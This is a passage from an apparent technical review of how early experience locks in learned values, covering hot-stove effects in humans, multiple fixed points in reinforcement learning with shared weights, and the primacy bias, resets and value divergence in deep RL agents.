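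*Connectionist simulation of attitude learning* (Eiser, Fazio and colleagues, 2003) reports much the same pattern in an artificial neural network trained on the same beans. When the network received feedback on every bean, it learned to classify them all correctly. When it received feedback only on beans it chose to eat, it still identified nearly all the bad ones but only 70% of the good ones. It also tended to rate beans it had never seen as bad, so avoiding some beans had affected how it judged others, as can happen when the same weights are used for many cases. Human players had an additional bias against unfamiliar beans that the simulation did not reproduce, so sampling does not explain all their behaviour.

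*The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning* (Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein, 2013) examines the effect of the very first outcome, which *BeanFest* does not isolate. It reanalyses an experiment in which 200 students chose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons. One button paid a fixed amount. The other, risky button paid either more or less than that, but about the same on average. Each problem lasted 100 trials, and students saw only the payoff of the button they pressed.

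When the first risky choice paid badly, students took the risky option on 31% of later trials. When it paid well, they took it on 47%. Chance alone decided the first outcome, so the gap is good evidence that this outcome affected later choices. The gap was still detectable on the hundredth trial. However, the two buttons were nearly equal in value, so students lost little by sticking with either. In simulations, Shteingart and colleagues found that the effect was largest under these conditions.

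Their modeling of the gap complicates the hot stove account. They fitted an ordinary Q-learning model to each student's choices. This model also avoids options with low estimates, but its gap vanished by the thirteenth trial. To match the students, they had to assume that the first result replaces the starting estimate entirely and that later results change it only gradually. The modified model gave 32% and 47%. When it also received the payoffs of both buttons, the gap fell to 5 percentage points. On this account, the first outcome strongly affects the estimate for an option, and avoiding that option then prevents later results from correcting the estimate.

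First impressions can also last when the learner keeps seeing new evidence. *First Impression Bias* (Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues, 2021) found that financial analysts made more optimistic forecasts for a company if it had done particularly well in the year before they began to follow it, and more pessimistic ones if it had done badly. Analysts can see a company's results whatever they forecast, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the reason.

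### Replications and learning traps

Recent replications have had mixed results. In a 2020 experiment by Harris and others, people chose between two identical options after seeing a misleading first sample. Those who won points on three quarters of draws had little reason to try the other option and kept their initial bias, while those who won on a quarter corrected it.

Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, repeated the experiment, testing gains and losses separately. Participants drew balls from two bags with identical contents. For the first 16 draws, the computer showed one bag 12 times and the other 4. On average, this led people to link the common colour with the bag they had seen more. They then made 84 free choices. Among the 300 people who could only gain points, the bias in beliefs faded whether wins were common or rare. Among the 301 who could only lose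 points, it persisted if losses were rare, and that group's estimates for the two bags still differed by 7 percentage points at the end, compared with 9 at the start.

The result suggests that false beliefs are harder to correct when people are trying to avoid harm. Someone who escapes a loss may credit their choice of bag and conclude that the other one would have been worse. But the remaining bias was small, and Vanlooy and colleagues caution that comparing the two experiments directly is risky because they ran them separately.

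Lock-in can occur without bad luck. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) describes a "learning trap" that can occur even if every option always has the same result. Suppose opening a package loses 1 point if it is both blue and square and earns 1 point otherwise, while leaving it closed earns nothing. Someone who opens a blue square package may decide that all blue packages are bad. Avoiding them prevents every loss, so the rule appears to work, but the person also misses the points from round blue packages. If the four combinations of color and shape are equally common, they earn an average of 0.5 points per package when they could earn 0.75.

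Rich and Gureckis found that people reliably fell into this trap, even when the experimenters took measures that should have helped them avoid it. In later studies reviewed by Liu and colleagues (2025), the trap persisted when people had many opportunities to test their rule. People in the trap often fail to notice when the rewards change.

*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with such a trap and learned the task's true structure better, although exploring can lead to losses. This fits the calculation for the fox, since a learner with more of its life ahead has more to gain from information. The experiment does not establish that this is why children explore.

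### A mistaken belief or a different value?

One might object that none of this concerns values, because the agent that left B and the agent that stayed both pursue reward, and one of them is wrong about where to find it. Denrell describes his research on the hot stove effect as a study of mistaken beliefs. The fox is an especially clear case, since its payoffs for rabbits and badgers never change and it learns only how likely it is to meet each. The asymmetry also disappeared in the full-feedback version of *BeanFest*, once players had the missing facts, which supports the objection.

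The other answer starts from how a simple reinforcement learning agent works. The greedy agent stores one number for B, which serves as both its belief about B's payoffs and its attraction to B. Nobody can tell it that B pays 0.6, because it can learn about B only by trying it. If "learned values" means the agent's value estimates or its choices in tests, then two agents that rank A and B in opposite orders have different values, whether or not one of them is mistaken.

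People fall somewhere in between. Fazio and colleagues sometimes call what their players acquired an "attitude" and sometimes a "false belief". They asked players whether a bean was good or bad, rather than whether they liked it, and they point out that most people think well of vitamin pills but would rarely claim to like them. Someone who learns from a friend that oysters are delicious may order some, but can only find out whether they like oysters by eating them.

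This suggests a test for any agent that can learn about an option without trying it. If someone tells the agent how much reward B gives and it switches to B, it was avoiding B because of a false belief. If it accepts the fact and still avoids B, its aversion has become partly independent of the belief that produced it. The second outcome is possible in Byrnes's model because the agent learns facts and desires separately.

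The distinction matters for predicting behaviour only if a correction ever arrives. In the two-option example, two thirds of the greedy agents end up choosing A, even though the reward function favours B. Someone who had read only the reward function would expect every agent to settle on B. To predict the actual result, they would also need to know the agent's exploration rule, which is part of its program but not of its reward function. The agents that avoid B do so because A looks better, not to protect their present preferences, and the lack of new evidence is a side effect.

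## When one reward function has several stable value functions

An agent that has wrongly given up on an option will usually recover if it keeps exploring, because each new try brings its estimate closer to the truth. Exploration can fail to correct the error when the agent uses one estimate for several situations. The estimate is then an average weighted by how often the agent meets each situation, which depends on its own behaviour. Two such agents can explore forever, average their results correctly and still end up with opposite preferences.

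### Two states that look the same

Suppose an agent has two actions, L and R, in an environment with two states it cannot tell apart. L always leads to state 1 and R to state 2. Taking L in state 1 gives a reward of 1, taking R in state 2 gives a reward of 2, and the other two combinations give 0. The agent ignores future reward and takes its less-preferred action on 5% of steps.

The agent's last action determines its present state, so an agent that mostly plays L is in state 1 on 95% of steps. Its average reward is therefore 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for L and 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 for R. Given these estimates, it prefers L and keeps playing it. An agent that mostly plays R is usually in state 2, where R gives a high reward, so it keeps playing R.

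| Usual action | Estimate for L | Estimate for R | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| R | 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.81 |

Each row is a fixed point, a set of estimates that further learning leaves unchanged on average. The agent in the first row earns about half as much reward as the other but has no reason to switch.

The fixed point an agent reaches depends on its history. If it plays R on a fraction p of steps, the average reward is 1 − p for L and 2p for R, so R looks better only when p is above one third. A tiny difference in the initial estimates can determine which fixed point the agent reaches. An agent that starts with estimates of 0.1 for L and 0 for R will mostly play L from the beginning, and an agent with the two estimates swapped will mostly play R.

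The agent can leave the worse fixed point by luck, but this is unlikely. With a step size of 0.1, seven exploratory choices of R in a row would be enough to reverse its preference. The probability of this in any given seven choices is less than one in a billion. If the step size shrinks over time, the agent needs longer and longer runs of exploratory R choices.

More exploration removes the worse fixed point only if the agent takes its less-preferred action more than a third of the time. At that rate, even an agent that prefers R earns only about 1 per step. An agent that explored heavily at first and less later would learn to prefer R and keep that preference. Reducing exploration would not help an agent that had already settled on L.

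Both agents are right about their own experience. For an agent that usually plays L, R's average reward is 0.10, and trying R more times at the same rate only makes the agent's estimate more precise. Something similar can happen to people. Someone who runs once a month is always unfit when they run and finds it miserable, while someone who runs every day may enjoy it. Both can accurately describe what running is like for them.

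### When the agent has too few weights

An agent may also share estimates between states that it can tell apart, because it has too few weights to value each one separately. Most of the theory concerns linear function approximation, in which

Q(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The designer chooses the features φ, which describe the state and action, and the agent learns the weights w. A table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own weight. Another special case groups the states and gives each group a single estimate.

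Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, built three small problems of this kind. The agent starts at A and goes left, through B and then D, or right, through C and then E. Going right earns 2 in total and going left earns 0, so B has a true value of 0 and C a true value of 2. But the agent shares one estimate between B and E, and another between C and D. It learns the values along its current path, chooses whichever path then looks better, and repeats. The three problems differ only in when the rewards arrive, which changes the values of D and E.

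| True values of D and E | Ratings of left and right after going left | Ratings of left and right after going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | The agent keeps to its first path |
| 1 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | It switches paths for ever |
| −1 and 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | It always ends up going left |

In the top row, an agent that goes left learns that D is worth −1. C shares D's estimate, so the agent rates going right at −1 and stays on the left. An agent that goes right learns that E is worth −1, which makes B look bad, so it stays on the right. An agent that starts by choosing at random ends up on the left if its initial probability of going right is a quarter or less.

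The agent can learn the values along either path without error, but it can misjudge the path it is not taking because it relies on estimates fitted to other states. The bottom row also shows that a reward function can be a poor guide to learned values even without path dependence, since every agent there ends up with the same wrong preference.

Young and Sutton then ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods on these problems, 30 times each. In the problem with two fixed points, all three methods produced two outcomes, although some runs of one actor-critic method seemed to reach neither. In the worst-case problem, all three consistently learned to go left. Q-learning first moved towards the better path, then abandoned it as its estimates became more accurate for the states it was visiting.

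### What the theorems guarantee

The convergence theorem for tables has no equally general counterpart for shared weights. Researchers have proved several weaker results, many of them about SARSA. SARSA resembles Q-learning, but it updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the highest-rated one.

SARSA can "chatter", meaning its weights keep moving back and forth between estimates suited to different policies, even as the step size shrinks. Gordon reported this behaviour in 1996, and his later paper *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that the weights still converge to a bounded region. The proof assumes a linear value function, step sizes like those in the tabular theorem, and an agent that explores at a fixed rate and changes its policy only between episodes. During each episode, learning pulls the weights towards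 the fixed point for the current policy. There are only finitely many such policies, so their fixed points all lie within a bounded region, and the weights must end up in one too. Gordon admits that the bound is too loose to show that the estimates are useful. Q-learning doesn't have this guarantee, because its weights can grow without limit.

*On the existence of fixed points for approximate value iteration* (de Farias and van Roy, 2001) showed that a method that repeatedly computes improved values and fits a linear function to them may have no fixed point. This can happen because an agent that always favours its highest-rated action can change its behaviour abruptly after a tiny change in its estimates. The paper also proved that at least one fixed point exists if the agent uses a softmax rule, which makes higher-rated actions more likely but changes the probabilities smoothly as the estimates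 change. *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa* (Perkins and Pendrith, 2002) proved a similar result for agents that see only part of the state, but neither result rules out several fixed points.

In *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, Perkins and Precup proved that an agent that finishes evaluating each policy before changing to the next will reach the same final policy from any starting policy if it meets two conditions. It must always give every action some minimum probability, and its behaviour must not change too sharply in response to changes in its estimates. The limit on how sharply it can change depends on the environment, and the theorem does not give a figure.

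The example with the two hidden states shows how this works and what it costs. Let the agent choose R with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(Q(R) − Q(L))/τ))

where τ is a "temperature" that makes the choice more random as it rises. At τ = 0.2 there are still two stable outcomes, in which the agent plays R less than 1% of the time or nearly always. At τ = 1 only one outcome is left, and the agent plays R about 80% of the time wherever it starts. Early history no longer matters, but the agent earns about 1.33 per step, compared with 1.81 for the agent that settled on R and explored 5% of the time. Perkins and Precup warn of this cost, because an agent that must respond gently cannot take full advantage of what it has learned.

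In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) extended the result to SARSA agents that adjust their policy at every step. In a corrected version from November 2026, they prove convergence when the number of states is finite, the value function is linear, exploration stays above a fixed minimum and behaviour is sufficiently smooth. Designers often want exploration to fall to zero late in training, but Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro see little hope of meeting the smoothness condition as it does.

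Most practical agents fall outside these conditions. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that the usual rule, which picks the highest-rated action except for occasional random moves, acts like a smooth rule with an extremely steep response. They prove that a version of SARSA that keeps the weights within a fixed ball reaches a bounded region, however steep the response is. If the rewards are not too large, this region is much smaller than the ball. The proof does not show that two runs will reach the same weights within it.

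Even with the same reward function and starting weights, runs may learn different policies. In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) tested a simplified version of the deep Q-network (DQN), the program that learned to play Atari games with a neural network and a replay buffer. They replaced the network with a linear function of two weights, which could represent the true values exactly. The environment had two states and two actions. Three runs started from the same weights, which already favoured the best policy. One run kept the best policy, another settled on a worse one, and the third kept switching between two worse ones. Only chance differed between the runs, so this is a clear case of path dependence.

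To explain such results, Gopalan and Thoppe divide the possible weights into regions, one for each policy that the agent might prefer. Within a region, learning pulls the weights towards a single target. If the target lies inside its own region, the agent can settle there. If two neighbouring regions both push the weights towards their shared border, the agent keeps switching between the two policies. They proved that, as long as the weights stay bounded, every run of Q-learning or SARSA ends up in one of the sets of weights that this analysis allows, but chance may decide which one. When the values are stored in a table, the pulls combine to drive the estimates towards the true values, so the agent can't get stuck on wrong ones.

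The number of fixed points can depend on how much the agent explores. In *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, Lim and Lee (2025) give an example with one state, two actions with rewards of 0.5 and 0.48, and a single shared weight, where the equation has no solution, one solution or several depending on the exploration rate. They also found problems in which Q-learning converges and a related method does not, and others where the reverse is true, so the reward function and the features together do not determine the result.

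### What restores a single answer

If the agent in the first example could see which state it was in, it would learn four estimates. L would be worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and R would be worth 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Every agent that kept exploring would arrive at these numbers. An agent that ignored the future would still play L in state 1, but one with a discount factor above one half would give up that reward to reach state 2 and stay there.

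One bit of memory can do the same job here, because the agent's last action reveals its present state. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes agents that can write to a few memory bits and read them along with their normal observations. With enough bits, the best policy of this kind is as good as one that uses the whole history. But the agent still has to learn what to write, and it may fail.

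Another solution is to train every agent on the same fixed record. If L and R each appear half the time in random order, all the agents estimate L at 0.5 and R at 1.0, so they prefer R. If R makes up only 20% of the record, they estimate L at 0.8 and R at 0.4, so they prefer L. The agents agree in both cases, but whoever collected the record determined which option they prefer.

When future rewards count, learners trained on the same fixed record are not always guaranteed to agree. Melo and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a linear function and a fixed way of choosing actions converges to a single answer if the data adequately covers the actions of every policy the agent might come to prefer. This condition becomes stricter as the future matters more. If the features have the same size for all actions, it requires a discount factor below about 0.71, and they expect practical problems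 to meet the general condition only rarely. Learning may still converge when the condition is not met.

Another remedy, from Lim and Lee, is to pull the weights constantly towards zero, as in some of the image-classifier experiments by Das and colleagues. If the pull is strong enough and the data distribution is fixed, Q-learning reaches the same answer from any starting weights. The pull also changes that answer. Even when there is only one answer without the pull, it can lead to a poor policy.

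Holding the training data fixed may also make the resulting policy worse. In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy studied agents that group states together and found benefits in weighting each state by how often the resulting policy visits it. An agent that learns from its own behaviour does this automatically. The feedback that produces several fixed points therefore also directs the agent's limited capacity to the states that matter for its policy.

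### Do large networks avoid the problem?

A large network is more like a table because it can give different states different values. Young and Sutton tested this on a very small scale by training DQN agents on versions of their three problems. Some networks had two hidden units, too few to value every state separately, and others had four. The agents with four hidden units learned to perform well on all three problems, although very slowly on the worst-case one.

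With two units, many runs on the problem with two fixed points first approached the worse one, but all 30 eventually reached the better one. Young and Sutton could not say whether DQN generally escapes this way or whether their set-up was responsible. In the worst-case problem, most two-unit runs settled on the worse path, and the other seven kept switching.

This supports the idea that extra capacity helps, but it is weak evidence about networks with millions of weights. An Atari game takes up only 2 to 4 kilobytes, while an agent that plays it may have more than 4,000 kilobytes of weights. Young and Sutton expect future agents to face worlds much larger than themselves, where capacity will be scarce again. They also say that even a network with spare capacity could show similar effects, because training never fits its estimates perfectly.

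The two-weight agent of Gopalan and Thoppe is a further reason for caution, because it could represent the correct values but often failed to learn them. The Atari experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues showed that large networks do not reliably learn the same values either, although a lack of data about some actions could explain those differences without separate fixed points.

Adding weights to a network does not help if the network never receives the missing information. In the example with the two hidden states, a network without memory receives the same input in both states, so it must give the same output whatever its size. It therefore has the same two fixed points as the agent with two numbers.

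## The primacy bias: overfitting to early data in deep reinforcement learning

An agent can store all the data it needs and still fail to learn from it. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) attributed many such failures to overfitting to early experience. A network overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on others. They called this early overfitting the primacy bias, after people's tendency to generalise from the first few facts in a series and pay less attention to later ones.

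### Why old experience gets more training

Agents with a replay buffer often train on random samples from everything they have stored. An old step has been available for longer, so the agent has usually trained on it more often. Suppose the agent makes R updates after each new step and draws B stored steps for each update. When the buffer holds t steps, each draw has a 1 in t chance of picking any particular one. Over a run of T steps, the agent therefore uses the step it stored at time i about

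B × R × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/T) ≈ B × R × ln(T/i)

times. In a run of a million steps, with one update per step and batches of 256, the agent uses the 1,000th step about 1,770 times, the 500,000th about 177 times and the 900,000th only 27 times. A third of the 1,000th step's uses come before step 10,000, when the agent has collected just 1% of its eventual data.

R is the replay ratio. Designers raise it when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a physical robot, because extra updates let the agent learn more from each step. At 32 updates per step, the agent would use the 1,000th step almost 57,000 times.

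Nikishin and colleagues first tested an extreme case. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common method for controlling simulated bodies, to train a four-legged body to run. The agent collected 100 steps of experience and made 100,000 updates on them before switching to the normal rate of one update per step. Each update used a batch of 256 steps, so the agent used each of the 100 steps about 256,000 times. It then gathered almost a million new steps but did not recover.

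Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system would train this way. Their next experiment used a more realistic nine updates per step, and the agent still performed poorly. They then gave its stored data to a new agent with random weights, which improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The data was therefore good enough to learn from, and the problem lay in the old agent's networks.

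This differs from lock-in through avoided options, where the agent never collects the data that would correct it. The new agent also had an advantage over the passive agents of Ostrovski and colleagues because it went on to collect its own data.

### How resets work

If the stored data is good and the network is the problem, a programmer can replace the network and keep the data. The procedure has four steps:

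1. The agent trains normally and stores its experience.
2. After a fixed interval, the program gives some or all of the network's layers new random weights. It also clears the optimiser's running averages for those weights.
3. The replay buffer stays as it is.
4. Training resumes, and the new weights learn from everything in the buffer as well as from new experience.

Performance dropped immediately after a reset, but in the tasks that Nikishin and colleagues show in detail, it recovered quickly, in one case within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful.

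The best amount to reset varied by agent. For SPR, which plays Atari games, the researchers reset only the last of five layers, every 20,000 steps. For SAC, they reset every layer every 200,000 steps, and for DrQ, which learns control tasks from images, they reset the last three of seven layers at the same interval. They suggest that Atari agents have more to lose from a full reset because much of what these agents learn is how to interpret the screen.

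They tested SPR on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games with limited play, and the other two on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks with simulated bodies. The scores below are averages that leave out the best and worst quarters of runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Agent and benchmark | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari 100k | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
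| SAC, DeepMind Control Suite | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ, DeepMind Control Suite | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

The intervals for SAC overlap, so its gain is less certain than the other two. The comparison is otherwise demanding, because each score uses the best replay ratio that Nikishin and colleagues found for that method.

Resets helped more at high replay ratios, improving SPR by over 40% at four updates per step and more than doubling SAC's performance at 32. They also helped more when the agent learned from longer sequences of rewards, which vary more by chance and so may be easier to overfit. Resets worked even when the new weights came from the same random seed as the old ones, so an unlucky set of starting weights cannot be the whole explanation.

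Some tasks showed no sign of the problem. In cheetah-run, where a two-legged body has to run, SAC consistently succeeded at 32 updates per step without resets, and resets only caused brief dips in performance. But in hopper-hop and humanoid-run, agents with resets surpassed their earlier performance.

### The rival explanation

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues repeated the priming experiment in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) and examined the agent's value estimates. They trained SAC on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. The agent collected 1,000 random steps, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without new data. During these updates, its estimates rose to extreme levels, even for actions it had taken and stored. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and estimates that keep growing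 beyond that must be wrong.

With more priming, the estimates grew larger and the agent took longer to start learning, though in many runs it did eventually learn. Hussing and colleagues concluded that learning after priming is possible but slow, because the agent first has to unlearn its inflated estimates.

They think this divergence starts with actions the agent has not tried. Suppose a network has a single weight w. Its estimate is w for an action in the buffer and 1.1w for an untried action in the next state. The true value of both is 0. If the recorded step gave no reward and the discount factor is 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 1.1w = 1.089w, which is higher than the current estimate whenever w is positive. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.0089. An estimate that starts at 1 exceeds 7,000 after 1,000 updates.

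Trying the action would correct the error. If the action ends the episode without reward, an update on that experience multiplies w by 0.879, which cancels about 14 of the upward updates. So w stops growing once about one in 15 samples is of this kind. The agent corrects overrated options by trying them, as the greedy agent did, but only if new experience arrives fast enough. At a high replay ratio, the agent makes many updates between new steps.

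To test this idea, Hussing and colleagues added a penalty that kept the agent's chosen actions close to those in its buffer. The estimates grew much less but still diverged somewhat. The optimiser, Adam, may also contribute because it carries over part of its earlier adjustments, which could push a rising estimate higher.

The same problem occurred without priming. On humanoid-run at 32 updates per step, value estimates diverged at arbitrary times, sometimes well after training began. The critic's errors on its own training data became very large, whereas an overfitted network should have small errors on that data.

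Their remedy is a small change to the critic. Before the last layer, the network rescales its vector of internal features to length 1, so only the last layer can make an estimate large. In the priming test, this removed the divergence completely, and the agent began to learn as soon as priming ended. Across a set of control tasks, the normalised agent with eight updates per step matched the average score of an ordinary agent with resets and 32 updates per step.

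### Which evidence separates the two accounts

Some of the best-known results fit both accounts. A reset removes overfitted features and inflated estimates alike, and a fresh network fed with a failing agent's data starts without either. A high replay ratio makes both problems worse. The accounts differ in other predictions:

| | If overfitting is the cause | If divergence is the cause | What experiments found |
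|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for stored data | Accurate, at least for early data | Far too high | Far too high |
| Start of the trouble | Mostly early | Whenever the data leaves important actions untested | Arbitrary times on humanoid-run |
| Recovery after priming | Poor even with new data | Slow, as new data corrects the estimates | Slow on finger-spin, with some runs stuck; none within about a million steps on quadruped-run |
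| Limiting the size of features | No special benefit | Large benefit | Large benefit |
| Using old data less | Benefit | No special benefit | Some evidence of a benefit |

The first, second and fourth rows favour divergence. The two recovery results are harder to compare because the research groups used different tasks and different amounts of initial data. Hussing and colleagues also describe one way a primed agent can get stuck. Its estimates sometimes fall abruptly from very high to very low, while the network's features become much less varied. Only some networks recover after seeing new data, which may explain the failure that Nikishin and colleagues observed.

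Hussing and colleagues question only part of the earlier explanation, and they accept that divergence may not be the only cause of failure at high replay ratios. Nikishin and colleagues wrote that the primacy bias has several causes, and they had seen divergence themselves. In one of their examples, a DrQ agent learning to make a simulated walker stand severely overestimated the value of its actions and earned almost no reward. With resets, it learned to stand well.

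*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) argues that resets alone are not enough because old steps continue to dominate the samples. By the earlier formula, a network reset at step 500,000 will use every step from the first half about 177 times by the end of the run, but the 900,000th only 27 times. In an experiment it describes as small, the paper measured the critic's error across the whole buffer every 100,000 steps and found that resetting did not remove the primacy bias. Its full method gives old data less weight and also normalises the networks, so a designer need not choose between the two explanations.

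### How loss of plasticity differs

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the primacy bias by the kind of error involved. A network that has lost plasticity becomes less able to reduce its error on its current training data, whereas one with a primacy bias may fit the new data but, because of its earlier training, generalise from it worse than a fresh network would. A diverging critic is a third problem, in which the weights may be changing rapidly in the wrong direction.

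Researchers can test a trained network's plasticity by giving it new inputs with random labels and measuring how well it fits them. Random labels contain no pattern to generalise from, so the test measures only whether the network can still change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms behind the loss of plasticity, which do not always occur together: some units output zero for every input, the weights grow large, and the features become less varied. It also cites Dohare and others (2024), who found that standard networks lost all plasticity within a few million updates when trained on one task after another.

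Large weights matter because an adjustment of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. Lyle and colleagues call the size of the adjustments relative to the weights the effective learning rate. With Adam, it falls tenfold if the weights grow tenfold. They propose that a network with a primacy bias keeps its early features and recombines them to fit new data. They temporarily raised the effective learning rate to replace those features, which improved generalisation in image classification and reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the results of Das and colleagues, who erased early differences partly by using larger steps.

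Researchers often use "plasticity loss" for both inactive units and runaway value estimates, but Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, found that one can occur without the other. They trained SAC agents with very wide critics and no normalisation. In HalfCheetah, another running task, more than three quarters of the critic's units became almost inactive at 16 updates per step, but its value estimates stayed moderate and the agent's return was still rising after 60,000 steps.

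In Walker2d, a walking task, a safety check stopped runs whose critic errors or value estimates exploded. With four updates per step, it stopped 31 of 64 runs within 80,000 steps, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. The growth of the value estimates by step 15,000 usefully predicted which runs would fail and when. The share of inactive units predicted this no better than chance.

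### Training at high replay ratios without resets

If divergence and growing weights cause most of the trouble, a network that controls both should not need resets. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) introduces such an agent, SimbaV2. It rescales most of its weights to a fixed length after every update, and also rescales its internal features to a fixed length. To limit the effect of extreme values, it rescales rewards and predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of a single number.

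On 57 control tasks, SimbaV2's average score without resets rose from 0.848 at one update per step to 0.892 at two and 0.911 at eight, though the last two scores have overlapping intervals. On two sets of especially hard tasks, its predecessor, Simba, stopped improving beyond one or two updates per step unless it used resets. Resets slightly reduced SimbaV2's performance on those tasks because the agent lost time relearning. To check which change mattered, Lee and colleagues removed the normalisation but kept the other two features, and the agent no longer improved with more updates per step.

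*Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) reports a similar result with a different base method, CrossQ, which normalises each batch of data inside its networks. Once its developers also normalised its weights, the agent trained reliably at up to five updates per step without resets.

Normalisation can prevent divergence but also reduce reward. When Bu and colleagues added a common form of it to their Walker2d critic, none of 32 runs diverged, compared with 17 of 32 runs without it. But in the 15 pairs where neither run diverged, the normalised agents received about a third as much reward. Using standard-sized networks also helped prevent divergence. At 16 updates per step, none of 24 Walker2d runs with standard networks diverged within 40,000 steps, whereas all ten runs with the very wide networks did.

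As of late 2026, divergence looks like the main cause of the worst failures at high replay ratios, at least in agents like SAC, but it doesn't explain all the effects of resets. Hussing and colleagues got their best average results at 32 updates per step by combining normalisation with full resets, and resetting the actor alone accounted for much of the gain. In the HalfCheetah experiments by Bu and colleagues, no run diverged, yet a periodically reset critic ended ahead in all six paired comparisons. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025), which introduced the improved CrossQ, notes that researchers do not yet fully understand why resets work.

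The remaining problems seem to depend on the task. On hopper-hop, ordinary SAC with resets did better than the normalised agent. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to guard against overestimation. Hussing and colleagues suspected that this made the agent's value estimates too pessimistic and that resets partly corrected them. With a single critic, the normalised agent no longer got stuck and did better than the agent with resets, but in some other tasks a single critic made learning unstable.

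Resets can also fail where normalisation works. On tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than random behaviour, but with normalised features the agent performed very well even at one update per step. An agent needs to learn something useful before each reset, because otherwise the new network trains on a buffer of poor data.

The number of updates and the design of the network therefore matter for predicting learned values, as does the reward function. The harm from early experience is also largely avoidable, because a programmer can make the same reward function and replay ratio work by changing only the network.

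### Early training in language models

Researchers have begun to use the term "primacy bias" for other kinds of learning. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) measure it as a lasting gap in performance between two networks. One network trains on other data first, while the other trains on the target data from the start, and both then go through the same later training. This measure is close to path dependence as defined earlier because it applies once performance has settled.

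In their image experiments, the other data were pictures with random labels. Small networks remained worse at the target task even though they were large enough to learn it, but the gap almost disappeared in sufficiently wide networks. The wide networks used sets of units that overlapped less for the two kinds of data.

They also trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Some models spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish and the second half mostly on English. These models ended with higher error on English than models that began with it. However, the English-first models also saw far more English in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

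*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) applies the idea to language models rewarded when a program confirms that their answer is correct. The early experience here is the model's pre-training on text. When training mixed easy and hard problems, models improved mostly on the easy ones, and their internal features changed very little. Long training on hard problems taught them more but made them forget how to solve some easy ones.

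In a smaller test with handwritten digits, Nguyen and colleagues also controlled the earlier training. They pre-trained a classifier on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then used reinforcement learning. The share of test images it could classify correctly at least once in several attempts eventually fell, even when the reinforcement learning data contained every digit equally often. This did not happen to a classifier that started from random weights. Pre-training can therefore limit what a network later learns from rewards, although the experiment measures the network's abilities and provides little evidence about its preferences.

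### Agents that learn a world model

In model-based agents, early data can also do lasting damage to the world model. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, studied MBPO, which learns a world model from real experience, uses it to generate simulated experience, and trains a SAC agent mostly on that simulated experience. On Hopper, a task with a one-legged body, resetting the agent greatly improved ordinary SAC at 32 updates per step but made MBPO worse.

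The performance of the agent inside MBPO improved as its updates per step rose from 1 to 40 and declined only at 80. The world model was more sensitive to extra training. MBPO updates it once every 250 steps by default. Doubling that rate made little difference, but multiplying it by five or ten clearly reduced performance. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the agent overfits less because the world model supplies it with plentiful, slightly noisy data, whereas the world model has only real experience to learn from.

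They therefore reset the world model but not the agent. For MBPO, they reset the last two of the world model's four hidden layers every 20,000 steps. They also tried the method on DreamerV2, which learns from images and trains its actor and critic entirely on simulated experience. There they replaced the weights of one component with a mix of 80% new random weights and 20% old ones. The table gives average scores from five runs per task, with 95% intervals.

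| Agent and task | World-model updates | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO, Hopper | 10 × default | 2,631 (1,935–3,120) | 3,123 (3,024–3,361) |
| MBPO, Walker2d | 10 × default | 2,398 (943–3,782) | 3,266 (2,411–4,053) |
| MBPO, Humanoid | 10 × default | 3,135 (2,916–3,289) | 4,104 (4,023–4,254) |
| MBPO, HalfCheetah | 10 × default | 11,847 (10,384–12,483) | 11,748 (11,543–11,894) |
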